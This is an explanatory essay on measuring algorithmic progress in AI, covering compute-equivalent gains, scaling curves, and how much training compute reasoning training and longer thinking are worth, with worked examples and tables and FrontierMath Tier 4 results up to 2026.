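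Erdil and Besiroglu explain that early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match the best recent ones, so at a hard enough target algorithms get the credit for almost all of the improvement. Their equation shows how this happens. Leaving out random noise, it is

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D)$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $C$ depends on training compute, $D$ depends on the number of training pictures, and both rise with the year as algorithms improve. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. However large $C$ becomes, accuracy cannot exceed $\sigma(D)$. With their central estimates, $\sigma(D)$ for a 2012 model trained on AlexNet's pictures is about 86%. On this model, no amount of compute would have taken AlexNet's methods to 88% without more data.

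Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the ceiling could be anywhere from 77% to 91%, and Erdil and Besiroglu caution against using the model far outside the data. Their work still supports Hernandez and Brown on the direction of the error, since harder targets give faster progress. It also shows why we shouldn't expect a single corrected number to replace the 44, because the answer can take almost any value close to the ceiling.

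Their preferred estimate is that effective compute doubles every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Epoch AI notes in its summary of the paper that this interval includes the 2020 study's 16 months. The choice of target cannot explain the whole gap between nine and 16 months, because the table gives a doubling time of less than eight months even for a target slightly easier than AlexNet's accuracy.

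### Why 7.5 million was meant to be conservative

Hernandez and Brown also estimated how much effective compute had grown for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018. OpenAI's earlier analysis had found that actual compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. They multiplied this by the 25-fold efficiency gain that their trend had reached by 2018, with ShuffleNet v2, to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. They call this estimate the most speculative part of their paper.

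OpenAI's researchers thought 25× was probably too low for frontier AI. Translation had gained about 60× in only three years, and Go and Dota 2 needed further gains of only 3× and 5× over five years to overtake image classification. Above all, the 25× leaves out the gains from first creating systems such as AlexNet, Seq2Seq and AlphaGo, which they thought might be worth 100× or more. Including a factor of 100 would raise the estimate from 7.5 million to 750 million, so the total depends heavily on a quantity that nobody has measured.

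The factor of 25 doesn't fit the paper's definition of effective compute well. Hernandez and Brown ask how much more efficient it was to train the leading models of 2018 than it would have been to scale up 2012 models to the same capability, with more parameters, data and tuning but no new ideas. Their experiment instead trained newer designs only until they matched a 2012 result. The two comparisons give the same factor if the scaling curves are parallel, but the experiment didn't test whether the saving was the same at the scale of the largest 2018 runs, which used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

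The mismatch could also make the estimate too high. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, Erdil, Besiroglu and others suggest that algorithmic progress, through distillation for example, may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it adds new ones. Hernandez and Brown found a saving of this sort when they shrank ResNet-50 to a size better suited to AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed to reach that accuracy fell 2.1-fold, but shrinking a network doesn't raise the best achievable accuracy.

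Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and on which researchers agreed progress had been large. They acknowledged that the same techniques might have brought only small gains elsewhere, such as on certain reasoning tasks. Fast progress in translation and Go is therefore weak evidence that 25 was too low for AI as a whole.

Ajeya Cotra treated the first appearance of a capability differently in her 2020 forecast of when a "transformative" AI model would become affordable to train. In the passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown for steady, incremental progress. She separately considered the chance of a "breakthrough" that would make an impossible training run broadly feasible. Estimating that chance doesn't require guessing how much compute the old method would have needed. But Cotra wrote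 that she had done very little research on trends in algorithmic progress, and the retrospective identifies algorithmic progress as something the forecast got badly wrong.

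## How is an improvement converted into an equivalent amount of training compute?

Measuring AlexNet's contribution requires estimating how much compute earlier methods would have needed to perform as well. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe a general way to make such estimates. They studied techniques that improve a model after pre-training, such as fine-tuning it on better data or prompting it to reason step by step. Different techniques help on different tests, and it is hard to say whether ten more points on a mathematics exam is a bigger improvement than ten more points on a knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced it.

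### The four steps and a shortcut

They calculate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as follows:

1. Train a model with the old method and an amount of compute $C$, and measure its score, $p$.
2. Train a model with the same compute, apply the improvement, and measure its score, $p^*$.
3. Estimate $C'$, the compute the old method would need to score $p^*$ without the improvement.
4. Report the ratio $C'/C$.

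If the old method would need five times the compute to match the improved model, the CEG is 5. The definition assumes that every run makes the best use of its compute. If the old method's larger runs waste compute, $C'$ is too high and the CEG overstates the improvement.

Step 3 takes the most compute, since checking the answer means training the old method with $C'$. Davidson and colleagues worked from published results instead of running experiments, and they usually took a shortcut. If a small model with the improvement beats a larger model without it, then to match the small model, the old method must need more compute than the larger model used. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's therefore gives a lower bound on the CEG. For example, OpenAI researchers had GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each of a set of math word problems, and a fine-tuned copy of the model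 picked the most promising one. A 6-billion-parameter model with this help beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the CEG is more than 26.

If the small model falls just short of the larger one, Davidson and colleagues use the ratio as a rough estimate instead of a bound. If the old method has scores at three or more sizes, they can also fit a curve and read $C'$ off it.

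The lower bound is reliable only when the larger model was well trained. Step-by-step prompting improved Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by about as much as a ninefold increase in size. But the largest version of PaLM was trained on too little text for its size, so the figure is probably too high. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another company's models, they got between 1.2× and 2× on seven of eight tests, though most of these tests were also less mathematical. On the eighth, the estimate was 0.05×, even though the prompting raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by more than ten points. They call this estimate meaningless because that model had scored worse than a 52-billion-parameter one.

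### Compute as a unit of performance

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, had already used compute to measure the performance of programs that learn to play games. Game scores don't rise smoothly with training. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the program gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. A program needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20.

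Hilton and colleagues rate a model by its intrinsic performance, the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach the same average score. Intrinsic performance followed a power law in model size and amount of practice, much as performance does for language models. A CEG is the ratio $C'/C$, where $C'$ is the intrinsic performance of the improved model and $C$ is that of the plain model.

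A program that outscores every possible model in the family has no intrinsic performance, so the unit has the same limit as the CEG. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) instead replaced game scores with a variant of Elo, the rating system used in chess. Their fitted laws accurately predicted the performance of training runs up to about 100 times larger.

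### A worked example

The result depends heavily on the shape of the old method's curve, because $C'$ is a point on it. Test scores can't rise above 100%, so an S-shaped curve is a natural choice. One common version uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

Suppose the old method scores 50% with compute $C$, which means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Each tenfold rise in compute adds 1.386 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by four. For an improved model that scores $p^*$ with compute $C$,

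$$\text{CEG} = 10^{\,\ln\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\right)/1.386}$$

A score of 80% means odds of 4, so the CEG is 10. A score of 95% means odds of 19 and a CEG of about 130, and 99% gives a CEG of about 2,000. Going from 95% to 99% therefore multiplies the CEG by more than 15.

Now suppose the old method levels off at 90%, perhaps because the remaining questions need facts missing from its training text. The curve still passes through 50% at $C$ and has the same form, except that the log-odds are now calculated from the score divided by 90%.

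| Score with the improvement | CEG if the old method can approach 100% | CEG if the old method levels off at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10× | 22× |
| 89% | 32× | 1,200× |
| 95% | 130× | No answer |
| 99% | 2,000× | No answer |

The old method's smaller runs would barely distinguish the two curves. With a tenth of the compute, the curves give scores of 20% and 21%, and with a hundredth, 5.9% and 6.5%. A researcher with data only up to $C$ could easily pick the wrong curve and report 130× for a score that the old method would never reach.

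### When the number means something

If the old method can't reach the new score at all, no value of $C'$ exists, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined at that level. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many systems that let a model act as an agent, because a language model can't do the relevant tasks on its own.

Researchers also need measurements of the old curve near the new score, so that they don't have to extrapolate far. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models with between $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ and $7.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP and tested them on MMLU, with and without the ability to look up passages from the training text. They fitted an S-curve to the plain models' scores, with a floor of 25% for guessing and a ceiling of 94% from an earlier study of the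 exam. For four of the five models, the $C'$ they needed was no larger than their biggest run, to within rounding. For the fifth, it was about three times larger.

The old method also needs enough training data at $C'$. In well-balanced training, the amount of text grows with roughly the square root of compute. Fang and colleagues' largest run used 130 times the compute of their smallest and about 11 times the text, and it already went through one small mathematics collection more than 550 times. By the same rule, the old method would need about 45 times as much text to use 2,000 times the compute. If that much text does not exist, nobody could carry out the run at $C'$.

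### One improvement, many numbers

The CEG of a single improvement can differ enormously between tests. Google researchers fine-tuned PaLM on scientific papers, using a cleaning process that kept the mathematical notation most processes strip out. The resulting model, Minerva, took about 10% more compute than PaLM. Davidson and colleagues summarise the gain as about 5× on science tests and more than 67× on mathematics tests. The second figure comes from the shortcut, since Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion. They also fitted a curve in which scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

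| Test | Cleaned data | Cleaned data and majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 1,700× | 1,200,000× |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67× | 2,400× |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5× | 6× |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exam questions) | 5× | 12× |

In majority voting, the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. The sizes of the gains are more closely related to a test's difficulty than to its subject, as GSM8K is a mathematics test with a gain of only 5×. Davidson and colleagues call some of the figures implausibly high and suspect that a straight line is the wrong shape. The largest PaLM model was only about 67 times the size of the smallest, so the 1,700× figure extrapolates far beyond the data.

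A very high CEG can also mean that extra compute does little to improve the old method's score on that test. If PaLM barely improves on MATH as it grows, even a modest gain from cleaner data will convert to an enormous amount of compute.

CEG estimates vary even more widely for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 version of GPT-3 for following instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned it on examples written by people and then used feedback training, which together used compute equal to about 0.3% of GPT-3's training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate a CEG of more than 3,900 for following instructions, as measured by how often human judges preferred its answers. On three other language tests, including one of truthfulness, a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, for a CEG of more than 130. Many other tests showed no gain. The gain in following instructions is the least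 surprising, because the feedback training optimised the model for the judges' preferences.

### A rough common currency

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate because they usually drew on one paper per technique, and researchers who introduce a technique tend to report the tests on which it does well. They also warn that a CEG of 5 on one test doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help with many tasks.

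They still consider the measure useful because their main conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. Most of the techniques they studied had a CEG above 5, and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of pre-training. If a technique's estimated gain is 20× but its true gain is only 5×, the developer has still spent about 1% of the training budget on an improvement that would otherwise have cost several times the whole budget. A common unit also makes it possible to compare techniques that nobody tested on the same benchmark. For example, these figures can be compared with the estimate of roughly 10× for early reasoning models in Epoch AI's newsletter.

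The figures are much less useful for ranking individual techniques, since the choice of test can change the result more than a hundredfold. They also leave out the cost of running the model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that choosing the best of 100 solutions makes each answer about 200 times more expensive, which the CEG of more than 26 doesn't include.

### The scale of the measurement

Davidson and colleagues measured each gain at the scale used in the paper that introduced the technique, without trying to extrapolate. But many improvements are worth more at some scales than at others. The research organisation Forethought calls an algorithm scale-dependent if its advantage in pre-training loss over earlier algorithms grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) puts many past improvements in this group.

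Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single number with a function. If the old method uses compute $C$, the new one matches it with $C/f(C)$, and a CEG is the value of $f$ at one scale. They derive the function for DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. Their formula assumes that developers had followed a 2020 rule that favoured larger models. It gives a gain of about 1.2× at $10^{20}$ FLOP, 3.4× at $10^{22}$, 7.3× at $10^{23}$ and 18× at $10^{24}$.

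The gain can also shrink as models grow. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, added three standard improvements to small language models and measured how much sooner each model reached the loss of the plain version. The combined gain was 3.5× with about 50 million parameters and 1.8× with about 110 million. But they stopped training long before the models had finished learning, so the figures may partly reflect a faster start. Gains that shrink with scale are a common problem for developers, who have to test ideas on small models before they pay for a large run. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI).

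Gains after pre-training may also depend on scale. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a law to runs that combine pre-training with reinforcement learning. It finds that extra pre-training is the better use of a small compute budget, but reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the budget grows.

Fang and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to tell a real change with scale from a poor fit:

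| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain model | With look-up | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 × 10²¹ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3× |
| 1.9 × 10²² | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2× |
| 7.0 × 10²² | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7× |
| 1.7 × 10²³ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2× |
| 7.3 × 10²³ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9× |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the gain first rises and then declines as models grow. But the plain models don't sit exactly on the fitted curve. The second one scored 60.2%, while the curve gives about 58% for its compute, so the same calculation would give this plain model a CEG of about 1.5× with no improvement. One way to correct for this is to replace each model's actual compute with the compute at which the curve gives its plain score. The gains then become 7.8×, 4.9×, 4.3×, 4.0× and 4.0×, without the early rise or the drop at the largest scale.

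Even at a single scale, the gain can reasonably be measured in two ways. Davidson and colleagues ask how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one, but one could also ask how much less the new method needs to match the old one. The answers agree only if the two curves are parallel. In the invented example of a steeper curve, the improvement at the full budget is worth 4× by the first definition and 2× by the second.

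### Combining several improvements

If each technique multiplies effective compute by a fixed amount, whatever the scale and whatever else the developer has done, then techniques with CEGs of 2 and 3 have a combined CEG of 6. Davidson and colleagues doubt that this holds in general, since five techniques worth 20× each would together be worth 3.2 million×. They expected diminishing returns but did not have the data to check. They nevertheless multiplied more than 30× for fine-tuning by more than 130× for feedback training to get their figure of more than 3,900× for InstructGPT.

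Gundlach and colleagues tested on small language models whether separate gains multiply. They removed four later improvements from a modern Transformer, first one at a time and then all together. The product of the separate gains was 3.55×, but the measured combined gain was 1.33×. For the step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

They suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts are not designed for it, so this swap would overstate the value of modern engines. Similarly, removing one component from a modern Transformer may reduce performance by more than the component originally improved it.

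In other measurements, the combined gain is closer to the product of the separate gains. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, the separate gains from their three improvements multiply to 3.65×, and the measured combined gain was 3.48×. Fang and colleagues added majority voting and passage lookup to an existing 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on MMLU. Voting alone was worth 2.1× and lookup alone 3.6×, which multiply to about 7.5×, and the two together were worth 8.1×.

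In that last case, voting raised the score by 3.7 points and look-up by 6.1. Together they raised it by 9.4, slightly less than the sum, so the two techniques did not reinforce each other. The combined CEG is still larger than the product of the separate CEGs because the S-curve flattens near its ceiling, where each further point takes more compute than the one before.

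## How much training compute is reasoning training worth?

Majority voting raises a model's score by using more compute on each answer, but it leaves the model unchanged. Reasoning training teaches a model to use extra compute well by writing long chains of thought. OpenAI released its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's central estimate is that early reasoning models gained about as much on mathematics and science tests as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. That figure combines the effects of reinforcement learning and longer thinking, and it changes with the amount of each.

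### Practice on problems with checkable answers

A developer starts with a pre-trained model and a large set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with numerical answers or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, and the program checks the final answers. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the chains that led to correct answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with more problems.

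Reasoning training can take very little compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) gives the example of Phi-4-reasoning, a small Microsoft model. Its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems, for a total of about 46,000 answers. If they averaged 10,000 tokens, this stage took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for pre-training. But Microsoft had already fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so the figure is small partly because OpenAI had done some of the work.

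DeepSeek-R1 is a better guide to how much compute it takes to reach the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that its reinforcement learning took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 20% of the compute for pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives a much lower figure, 3.75%, for R1-Zero, a sister model, using DeepSeek's count of chip-hours. OpenAI has not published the amount for o1, but it has said that its successor, o3, used ten times as much.

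The other new input is test-time compute. Earlier models could write out their reasoning, but they gained little from doing so at great length. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in which reasoning training let a model productively use chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. These longer chains add to the cost of every answer, while reinforcement learning is a one-time cost for the developer.

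### An estimate of about ten

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. They treated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, as o1's likely starting point. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The result is a compute-equivalent gain for the whole reasoning training stage.

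On GPQA Diamond, the PhD-level science exam, the gain was about 9×. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, so the gain would still be at least 7.5× after counting the extra compute. They repeated the calculation with o1-preview, o1 and o3 on two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and again got gains on the order of 10×.

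Ho and Berg could make one similar comparison outside OpenAI, between two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", and Anthropic describes the version without it as an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They therefore assumed that 3.7 was 3.5 with some reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×, which is plausibly more than the gain from the Transformer or from mixture-of-experts models on these tests.

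The Claude models also allow a rough split of the gain between training and thinking. Dividing the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it gives the part due to thinking. Ho and Berg found that the two contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, a total of 10× would be about 3.2× from each.

Even this split is blurred, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, so some of the gain credited to training came from longer answers. Ord credits most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to longer chains of thought, and a smaller part to reinforcement learning at a fixed chain length. The two accounts differ partly in how they divide a gain that required both, because long chains helped little until training taught the models to use them.

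Extended thinking raised 3.7 Sonnet's output by a further 10 to 20 times, so a user could pay for 20 to 60 times as many tokens as with 3.5 Sonnet. In well-balanced training, a model pre-trained with ten times the compute would have about three times as many parameters and cost roughly three times as much per token. If its answers were as short as 3.5 Sonnet's, it would be far cheaper to use than a reasoning model of equal capability. Reasoning training saved the developer that larger training run but moved much of the cost to users.

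### Reasons to doubt the ten

Ho and Berg call several aspects of their own method "quite suspicious". When a gain is very large, the matching pre-training run may be "a purely fictional hypothetical" because there is not enough text for it. Developers could fill the gap with model-written text, but Ho and Berg expect this would substantially change how performance scales.

It is also unclear which models to compare. OpenAI may have built o3 from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, in which case some of the gain credited to reasoning came from a better starting model. DeepSeek documented its models well, but it partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, so V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training.

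The estimate is probably too low because it ignores progress in pre-training. The newer GPT models on the fitted curve tend to use better training methods as well as more compute, so the curve rises faster than it would for any one fixed method. A steeper curve reaches o1's score at a lower level of compute, which makes the estimated gain smaller.

Results also differ between tests. Ho and Berg looked at every benchmark on which Epoch AI had scores for a reasoning model and its counterpart, and about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. On most of the others, scores rose by more than five percentage points. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did little better than their counterparts on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction.

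One explanation is that developers can train most easily on tasks whose answers a program can check, and a program can check a sum more easily than a short story. This can't be the whole explanation, since o1 beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, even though OpenAI likely trained GPT-4.5 with more compute. Benchmarks favour checkable tasks, so the share of them that improved probably overstates how widely reasoning training helps in ordinary use.

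### A different gain for each amount of thinking

A compute-equivalent gain compares two methods that have the same input, training compute. Write $S_{\text{old}}(C)$ for the old method's score with training compute $C$. A reasoning model's score, $S_{\text{new}}(C, R, T)$, also depends on its reinforcement-learning compute $R$ and on the number of tokens $T$ that it writes for each answer. The gain $G$ is the number that satisfies

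$$S_{\text{old}}(G \cdot C) = S_{\text{new}}(C, R, T)$$

so $G$ changes whenever $R$ or $T$ does.

Suppose the old model scores 20%, and each tenfold rise in training compute multiplies its odds of a correct answer by four, as in the worked example for the S-curve. Reasoning training doubles the odds when the model writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Suppose also that a thousandfold increase in thinking has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in training compute, a ratio Ord takes from two earlier estimates.

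| Tokens per answer | Score of the reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% | 3× |
| 10,000 | 56% | 15× |
| 100,000 | 76% | 68× |

These are all gains for the same trained model, and none is more correct than the others. Ho and Berg found the same pattern in real models. Versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger thinking budgets tended to have larger gains. An estimate like "about 10×" therefore means little without the thinking budget used to measure it.

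A researcher can ask how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute, instead of looking for a single multiplier. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated in 2023, before reasoning models existed, that a developer could usually cut training compute by about a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times more compute on each answer. They expected far larger trades on tasks where answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests, because the model can keep trying until an answer passes.

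*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares the best-scoring models at different levels of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP used 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more thinking to reach the same score, although these two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The comparison also mixes models of different ages and from different companies, so some of the difference may come from better methods.

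OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b are a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla found that it scored higher at every thinking budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model did, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The amount of training compute that extra thinking is worth therefore depends on the task as well as the size of the model.

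A small model can make up for only so much missing training by thinking for longer. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising after some number of tokens, and models with more training compute reached higher scores. Still, longer thinking can replace enough training that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

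### What more reinforcement learning buys

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, one against reinforcement-learning compute and the other against test-time compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord reads both as covering a hundredfold range. On that reading, a hundred times more test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement-learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

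Each tenfold increase in thinking multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies them by two. Raising the score from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so it would take four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart supports this, with the score on a version of AIME rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning, which is slightly more than a doubling of the odds for each factor of ten.

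Ord combines this with the rate at which inference compute can substitute for training compute, and estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, the usual step between GPT generations, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The early gains still took little extra compute because reinforcement learning started at such a low level. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase for o3 raised total training compute only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount.

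Other OpenAI charts plot benchmark scores against the number of tokens each model uses, which gives a rough idea of progress after o1. Ord finds that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on tests of coding and science. At his exchange rate, using three times as many tokens is worth about twice the training compute. On these tests, each new model therefore added a gain worth about 2× the training compute, much less than the original 10×.

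Ord concluded in October 2025 that gains from reinforcement learning that required little extra compute were almost over. xAI had already suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would multiply total training compute by about 5.5.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the reliability of these slopes because Ord read them off a few points on charts without numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slopes. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, an improved recipe, ScaleRL, has more than twice the slope of GRPO, an older algorithm, although the experiments are much smaller than o1.

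That study describes the score $R_C$ after reinforcement-learning compute $C$ with a curve that levels off:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score before reinforcement learning, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that delivers half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how quickly the curve rises. If $B$ is 1, a run with ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gets 91% of the gain, so larger runs add little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that different methods have different ceilings, so a method that looks better in a small experiment can do worse at scale. More compute with the same recipe will not raise the score above $A$, so a developer who wants a higher score needs a better method, better problems or a better starting model.

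The size of the starting model also matters. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found that larger models learn more efficiently. Larger models usually did better at the same compute budget, though the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one early on because it used less compute per step and could train for more steps. A gain measured on GPT-4o therefore may not hold for a model ten times larger.

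There is no good public estimate of how quickly the method has improved. Companies publish so little about their post-training compute that, in February 2026, Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that nobody could reliably work out a trend. The falling cost of results that reasoning models have already reached is easier to track. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price of reaching that score fell only about threefold.

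### Calculations that need written steps

The comparisons so far all assume that a larger model could reach the same score without long chains of thought. For some calculations, certain networks provably cannot, however much training they get.

A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it must finish the whole calculation in that many rounds of parallel work. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) studies Transformers whose number of layers and bits of numerical precision stay constant as the input length $n$ grows. Without written steps, these networks can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of $n$.

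Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s lies outside AC⁰. A network with a fixed number of AC⁰-type layers must therefore fail on long enough strings, no matter how long it is trained. With a chain of thought, the task is easy because each step needs only the previous result and the next digit. For the string 1011, the model writes down whether the number of 1s so far is odd (1) or even (0) after each digit, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1.

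Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. With $T$ written steps, a Transformer with a constant number of layers can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can. Its internal representation of each token needs to grow only with the logarithm of $n$. In their experiments, chains of thought greatly improved accuracy on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, such as repeatedly squaring a number, and the improvement was largest for networks with few layers.

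If the network's numbers can be more precise, the limit loosens to a larger class, TC⁰, whose circuits can also take majority votes. These circuits can count, so they can solve the odd-or-even problem in one pass. Harder tasks, such as repeated squaring, separate the two kinds of network only if they are outside TC⁰, which is a standard assumption in complexity theory that the proof does not establish.

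The number of written steps also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that a chain of thought adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under the usual assumptions, such a model still cannot decide in general whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. A chain that grows in proportion to the input length lets the model solve more problems that require sequential steps.

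For the networks in the proof, no amount of training compute makes up for missing steps on long inputs, so the compute-equivalent gain does not exist. But GPT-4o could also write out its working, so the theorem doesn't show that it could never have matched o1. The theorem separates models that write intermediate steps from models that write none, while reasoning training mainly makes a model better at choosing the steps. The theorem is a reason to treat test-time compute as a separate input, but we can't use it to work out how much reasoning training added.

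It also covers only networks whose number of layers stays fixed while the input grows. Real inputs have a limited length, and developers can add layers, so a large enough model can do in one pass what a smaller one has to do in written steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor. A proof that some network could solve a problem also doesn't show that training will find that network. In practice, the set of tasks that need a long chain changes as models improve.

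### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its original 50 problems. Each condenses weeks of research into a question whose answer a program can check. According to QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%. A few days later, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported 6.3% for o4-mini, a reasoning model, and zero for GPT-4.1, which had no reasoning training. Epoch AI thought some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

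| Model | Date | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | July 2025 | Original | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Early 2026 | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | Corrected | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report the scores for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved. According to QbitAI, Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

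Corrections to the test explain only a small part of the rise. In June 2026, Epoch AI fixed 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, two of them public (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). GPT-5 Pro scored 19.5% on the corrected version, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that draws on Epoch AI's data. That is 6.5 points above its original score but still 78 points below Astra's. The leaderboard also lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 100% in late September.

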